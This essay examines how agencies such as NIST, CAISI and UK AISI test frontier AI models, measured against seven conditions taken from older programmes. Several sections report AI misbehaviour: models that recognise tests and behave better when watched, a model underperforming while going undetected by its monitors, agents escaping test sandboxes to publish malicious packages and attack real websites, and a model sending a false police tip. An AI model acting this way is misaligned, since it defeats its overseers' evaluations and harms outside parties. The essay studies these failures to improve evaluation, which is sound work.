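In July 2026 NIST launched a similar programme for AI models in general, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). It grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026) and measures how well they do useful work, while CAISI tests them for dangerous abilities.

The first three tests cover quantum dots (tiny structures that can hold single electrons), genomics and events in video footage. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, they use vision-language models, which process images and text. NIST had results from only one model at the launch and scheduled wider testing to begin in August.

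AITE keeps much of the face recognition programme's design. Developers take part voluntarily, and NIST tests their models on sequestered data with common measures. It publishes the scores and their uncertainties under each model's name. As before, a good result does not mean that NIST endorses the model.

The main change in NIST's (2026) plan is that an outside organisation can propose a useful task for models and supply a dataset for it that nobody else can access. A hospital, for example, might contribute scans and ask models to find tumours. It would learn how leading models performed on its own data without building a testing system. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests, including some on sensitive but unclassified government data.

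This flexibility makes the results harder to interpret. Face recognition scores have measured much the same task for twenty years, but a model's score on images of quantum dots is a poor guide to how well it can read a tumour scan. NIST's *FAQs* warns that results on the present tasks may not carry over to new ones. NIST will also have to judge whether each supplier's answers are correct, and in some fields experts may disagree.

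No large buyer yet relies on AITE the way border agencies and police forces relied on the face recognition tests. A laboratory that studies quantum dots might choose a model from the rankings, but developers are unlikely to compete hard for such a small market. NIST may attract more developers as it adds tasks that matter to large customers.

Requiring developers to submit their algorithms to NIST, which kept Amazon out in 2019, could also be a problem for testing advanced AI. A face recognition algorithm is small enough to send as a sealed file, but the most capable AI models need far more computing power, and their developers rarely let the weights leave their own servers. NIST promises to protect submitted models as sensitive government information, but a developer may still refuse to hand one over. If NIST sent its test questions to the company's servers instead, it would have to trust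 the company not to keep them.

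## When older testing practices carry over to AI

With its AI Technology Evaluation, NIST is extending a method that worked for face recognition to AI models in general. The method worked partly because of facts about face recognition that NIST did not have to arrange. Two photographs either show the same person or do not, and the software has no idea that it is in a test. The other older programmes also depended on circumstances that may be missing when the subject is a frontier model. Seven conditions matter most:

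1. The agency knows something that the developer does not.
2. The test has a correct answer, or the testers know where failure begins.
3. The tested version stays the same after testing.
4. The test brings out the system's full ability.
5. The result arrives before someone has to make a decision.
6. The test cannot harm anyone outside it.
7. The tester does not gain from a particular answer.

The face recognition tests came closest to meeting all seven conditions. A missing condition does not rule out a test if the agency can find a substitute.

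### Knowledge the developer lacks

A government test is most useful when the agency knows something the company could not find out. NNSA's tests of Claude depended on such knowledge, because only cleared staff could compare the model's answers with Restricted Data. The NSA's computer evaluators had less to add, because their criteria were public and the companies' engineers often understood the products better than the evaluators did.

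In AI, whether the agency or the developer has more expertise depends on the subject. Microsoft tests its own models regularly, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said in May 2026 that CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise". Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, also quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said that CAISI has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the large technology companies. An agency may therefore know which step in making a nerve agent defeats most amateurs, but lack the resources to ask a model about it ten thousand times. Developers also know much more than any agency about how they trained a model and why it behaves oddly.

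Sequestered questions are a partial substitute, since even an office with no state secrets can write questions that the developer has not seen. Sometimes the agency wants to keep its questions secret and the developer wants to protect its model's weights. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI and the non-profit OpenMined began working in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods might eventually let an agency test a model without showing its questions to the developer or taking possession of the weights.

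Testers also need more than knowledge. The 2024 *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends that outside testers have enough access, independence, expertise and resources.

### A right answer or a known point of failure

NIST checks face matches against identity records. The weapons laboratories have no comparable records to check an ageing warhead against, but they can estimate how far it is from failure.

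Some AI tests have equally firm answers. A model that returns the hidden string from a simulated network has broken in, whatever methods it used. Misbehaviour is harder to score. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published a definition of a "control incident", quoted in the National Law Review. It covers significant uninstructed actions by AI agents that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies, controls or security measures. If an agent repairing a website resets an absent employee's password to get into the server, and nobody had told it not to, evaluators must judge whether it broke an implicit policy and whether the breach was significant. The NSA's computer evaluators spent years arguing over vaguer terms in their own standard.

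Results also differ between settings. OpenAI built a test based on the attack on Hugging Face. It checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet in UK AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct because the tasks differed.

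Weapons scientists can use physics to work out what one experiment implies for another, but no comparable theory exists for an AI agent's conduct. Nobody can therefore calculate how far a well-behaved model is from misbehaving. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to the model's safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The best available substitute for a predictive theory is a wide range of tests, with a separate failure rate for each setting and no single overall score.

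### A version that stays the same

Warheads change slowly, and the laboratories can study how they age. Developers submit face recognition algorithms to NIST as sealed files, so a buyer can ask for exactly the version that NIST ranked. Each of the NSA's computer ratings applied to only one configuration and lapsed when the customer changed it.

Developers often change AI models while keeping their names. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, and only the later one finished Cooling Tower. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Tests change too. Within three weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI had corrected its scores on a medical benchmark that it had set up wrongly and updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

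Even an unchanged model can give different answers under similar conditions. Attendees at a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents noted that investigators may be unable to reproduce what an AI system did, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

An agency can easily rerun an automated benchmark on every new version, but repeating a month of expert red teaming or a trial with volunteers is harder. It could let a developer's own trained staff check minor updates, as the NSA did for computers in its lower classes, and retest major ones itself. Monitoring the model in use is another substitute, but it finds a fault only after the model has reached customers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, found growing demand for such monitoring but described its best practices and validated methods as "nascent".

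### Bringing out full ability

Companies that submit face recognition software for testing want a high score, so they tune it themselves. AI developers have no such incentive to show how well their models can help someone make a weapon, so the testers have to bring out that ability.

A careless test misses more of a model's ability on some tasks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's researchers gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more inference compute than most published tests allow.

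| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | AISI's limit, in tokens | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure is rough, because AISI used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

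Letting the models submit more than one answer raised their scores on all five main benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra tries added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not.

Testers should choose the condition that matches the danger. A hacker learns at once whether an exploit works, so a test with feedback is realistic for hacking. AISI gave the model credit if any of its answers was right, but a person who asks for a weapon design usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so even the 9.3-point gain would overstate the help that person gets.

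The wording of a request also affects test results. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. Choosing the best questions for each model separately raised scores by up to 0.08 compared with using a fixed set of questions.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a large experiment on six frontier models that varied the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The scaffold had little effect on measured safety when the researchers kept the question format the same. This does not contradict AISI's findings, which were about ability.

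In AISI's hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on their abilities. AISI recommends reporting performance across a range of token budgets, which an agency could also use to estimate roughly how much an attacker would have to spend. It warns that tests with a small fixed budget may understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, because newer models make better use of extra computation.

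### Models that recognise a test

Many AI models can tell a test from real use, a problem that none of the older programmes had to allow for. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. A score of 0.89 means that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one about 89% of the time. The newest model did best in each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families.

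Li and colleagues asked the question directly, so they did not measure whether a model thinks about tests unprompted or acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. Other researchers look for mentions of testing in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. According to Li and colleagues, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

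Results from 2026 are mixed. Apollo found mentions of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The fall is hard to interpret because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that signals inside Claude Mythos Preview suggested an unstated suspicion of testing in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. These percentages come from different tests and methods, so they cannot be used to rank the models.

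Testers may learn almost nothing from a test that the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 2% of runs (10% × 20%). They could correct the figure if they knew how often the model recognised tests, but they usually do not. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

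A test can also overstate how badly a model usually behaves, because the model may behave worse when it assumes that nothing in a simulation is real. Mythos 5 often reasoned this way when AISI recreated its July attacks.

A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on evaluations and found that it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. Astra was following an instruction, so this isn't evidence that it tends to underperform without being told to.

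Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real work. They can also examine the model's internal signals, although for a closed model they need the developer's help. Observing ordinary use avoids the problem best, since there is no test to recognise, but it comes too late to inform a decision about release.

### Results before the decision

The weapons laboratories' annual assessment could come a month late and still describe the same warheads. Delays made the NSA's computer ratings much less useful, because companies had sometimes replaced a product by the time the NSA rated it.

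AI models follow one another faster than computers did in the 1980s. AISI's study lists 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models with release dates from April 2025 to April 2026, an average of one every 33 days. Some were specialised versions, so the gap between flagship models is longer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days later. The 30 days of access under Executive Order 14409 are about as long as the average gap between the two companies' combined releases, and more than half the gap between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

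Thirty days is enough for some methods. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Forkast reports that the US government cleared GPT-5.6 on 26 June, which left OpenAI only 13 days before release to fix anything the testers had found. An uplift study takes much longer. The one at Los Alamos took 17 months from announcement to results.

An agency can save time by testing an unfinished version of a model, though the final version may differ. It could also keep laboratories and volunteers ready, so that only the model changes from one uplift study to the next. A developer can help by releasing a model to a few customers first and widening access as results from slower tests come in.

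### Keeping the test contained

NIST runs face recognition software on its own computers and does not let it contact outside servers. The nuclear weapons laboratories stop their plutonium experiments short of a chain reaction. Tests of an AI agent's hacking ability are harder to contain because they need tools, computers to attack and sometimes an internet connection. In 2026, several such tests reached real companies.

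Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to real systems from test environments that involved an outside firm, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. In one case, the model solved its exercise by publishing a malicious package in a public software library, and real computers downloaded and ran it. In a separate test, the testers told an OpenAI model that it had no internet access, but it did. The model attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as the testers' invented target. The evaluation company Irregular said its customers' disclosures all traced to the same fault in one test scenario.

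The attack on Hugging Face had a different cause. OpenAI had isolated the test environment, but its agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. A careful check before the test could have found Irregular's mistake, but probably not the software flaw.

Three cases in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000, whereas unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs in July, when the agents had open internet access. These rates depend on the test environment as well as the model, and they include only the cases that someone noticed. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of Mitiga, a security company that works in this field, gives an example of how slow detection can be: Anthropic took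 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The article counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached outsiders. It estimates that the true total is probably above 80.

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The advice covers five stages:

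- **Prepare:** Assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Use disposable machines where possible, and let agents connect only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway.
- **Detect:** Monitor the model, the software around it, the computer and the network. Plant "canaries", which reveal that an agent has left its permitted area.
- **Respond:** Stop the agent, pause similar ones, and keep the weights and logs that investigators will need.
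- **Recover:** Before restarting, check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- **Report:** Tell the organisations affected, and share details with CAISI, the NSA and, where appropriate, the public.

The agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If the developers had followed this advice in the spring, they might have prevented the accidental internet connections and would probably have discovered them sooner.

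The TechRadar article objects that the practices address the organisations running tests and offer little to those harmed by them. It also criticises the definition of a control incident for excluding cases where an attacker's hidden instructions misled the agent. The exclusion makes sense for studying what agents do on their own, but the distinction doesn't matter to a company whose server has been damaged. SC Media's columnist wants contracts to cover mistakes that are discovered later. If an evaluator discovers in October that it misconfigured a test in July, it should be able to tell each customer whose runs were affected. Those customers may need to discard their results as well as check for damage.

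Containment can also make a test less realistic. A sealed network is safer than the open one AISI used in July, but the agent may lack tools it would have in a real attack, and may more easily recognise that it is being tested. Testers can make a sealed network more realistic by putting copies of common websites and software libraries inside it.

### A tester who does not gain

NIST does not charge developers for its face recognition tests, and the weapons laboratories check each other's work. The commercial laboratories that took over computer evaluations were less independent because they relied on fees from the companies they evaluated.

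In AI testing, the tester often has a stake in the result. OpenAI's figures of 48% and 0% come from its own test, on which its new product did better than its old one. The NSA may want to use the hacking ability it measures. Even NIST now has a small stake, because it agreed in August 2026 to work with the Energy Department's Office of Science on the Genesis Mission, as ExecutiveGov reports.

A tester with an interest in the outcome can still produce correct results. OpenAI also published unfavourable findings about Astra, including its ability to hide underperformance. Such a tester can earn more trust by announcing in advance what would count as failure and by letting someone with the opposite interest repeat part of the test.

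### The argument over nuclear and aviation comparisons

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued in 2023 that the nuclear governance model would not work for AI. There are good reasons to agree. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, but an AI model is a set of files that a thief can copy. AI also differs from aviation because a model, unlike an airliner, may behave better when it recognises a test, and its developer can make major changes to it every two months.

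Comparisons with ordinary software can also fail. NIST's report on its May workshop warns that existing incident-handling methods "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants said that an agent's failure may unfold faster than people can respond.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, however, draws on American nuclear research in its call for established risk thresholds. NIST likewise based the October practices on its existing guide to computer security incidents. AI companies have adopted the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases have a long history in nuclear power and aviation. Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the main evidence for these arguments.

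Many of the older industries' testing practices do not depend on the physical differences that critics rightly point out. An AI developer can state in advance what would count as failure, invite a rival to look for mistakes, and keep the evidence after an accident. Numerical thresholds are much harder to carry over. Engineers can use long experience with similar pumps to estimate how often a reactor's pumps will fail. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate of how often a new AI agent will exceed its instructions, so a limit of one failure in a million tasks would be very hard to enforce.

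### Nuclear design knowledge and autonomous misbehaviour

The seven conditions give quite different answers for different risks.

| Condition | Knowledge of nuclear weapon design | Autonomous misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The agency knows more | Yes, it holds the classified data | Mostly no, since developers know their models best |
| There is a right answer | Usually, though it is secret | Often no, because the setting and human judgement matter |
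| The version stays the same | No, but testers can repeat the questions | No, and new tools or instructions can also change behaviour |
| The test brings out what the model can or would do | Largely, with reduced safeguards and enough tries | Poorly, if the model recognises the test |
| The result arrives in time | Probably, if the questions are ready | Only for common failures |
| The test can be contained | Yes, on an isolated classified system | Not reliably |
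| The tester has no stake | Partly, since the Energy Department also uses the models | Often no, since developers do much of the testing |

An agency testing for nuclear design knowledge can follow the older practice quite closely. It can put the same secret questions to each new model, have cleared experts mark the answers, and compare the score with the last model's. A high score would be a clear warning, and a low one would be fairly reassuring if the testers had checked that the model was not deliberately underperforming, for example by mixing in questions with published answers and looking for suspicious mistakes.

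A good result on misbehaviour is much weaker evidence. If an agent does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss the fault about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), even if the agent never recognised that it was being tested. Customers who gave the agent a million tasks a day would encounter about 100 such failures daily.

Testing before release can still catch common failures and show whether a model is better than its predecessor. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But this comparison doesn't establish how often either model misbehaves, so the main protection has to come from monitoring and being able to stop the agent and undo its actions.

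In May 2026, CISA (2026), the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave businesses similar advice in joint guidance on AI agents. They wrote that, until evaluation methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" (quoted by TinyFish). A developer can follow this advice while the model runs on its own servers, because it can withdraw a faulty version within hours. It can't recall the weights once it has published them.
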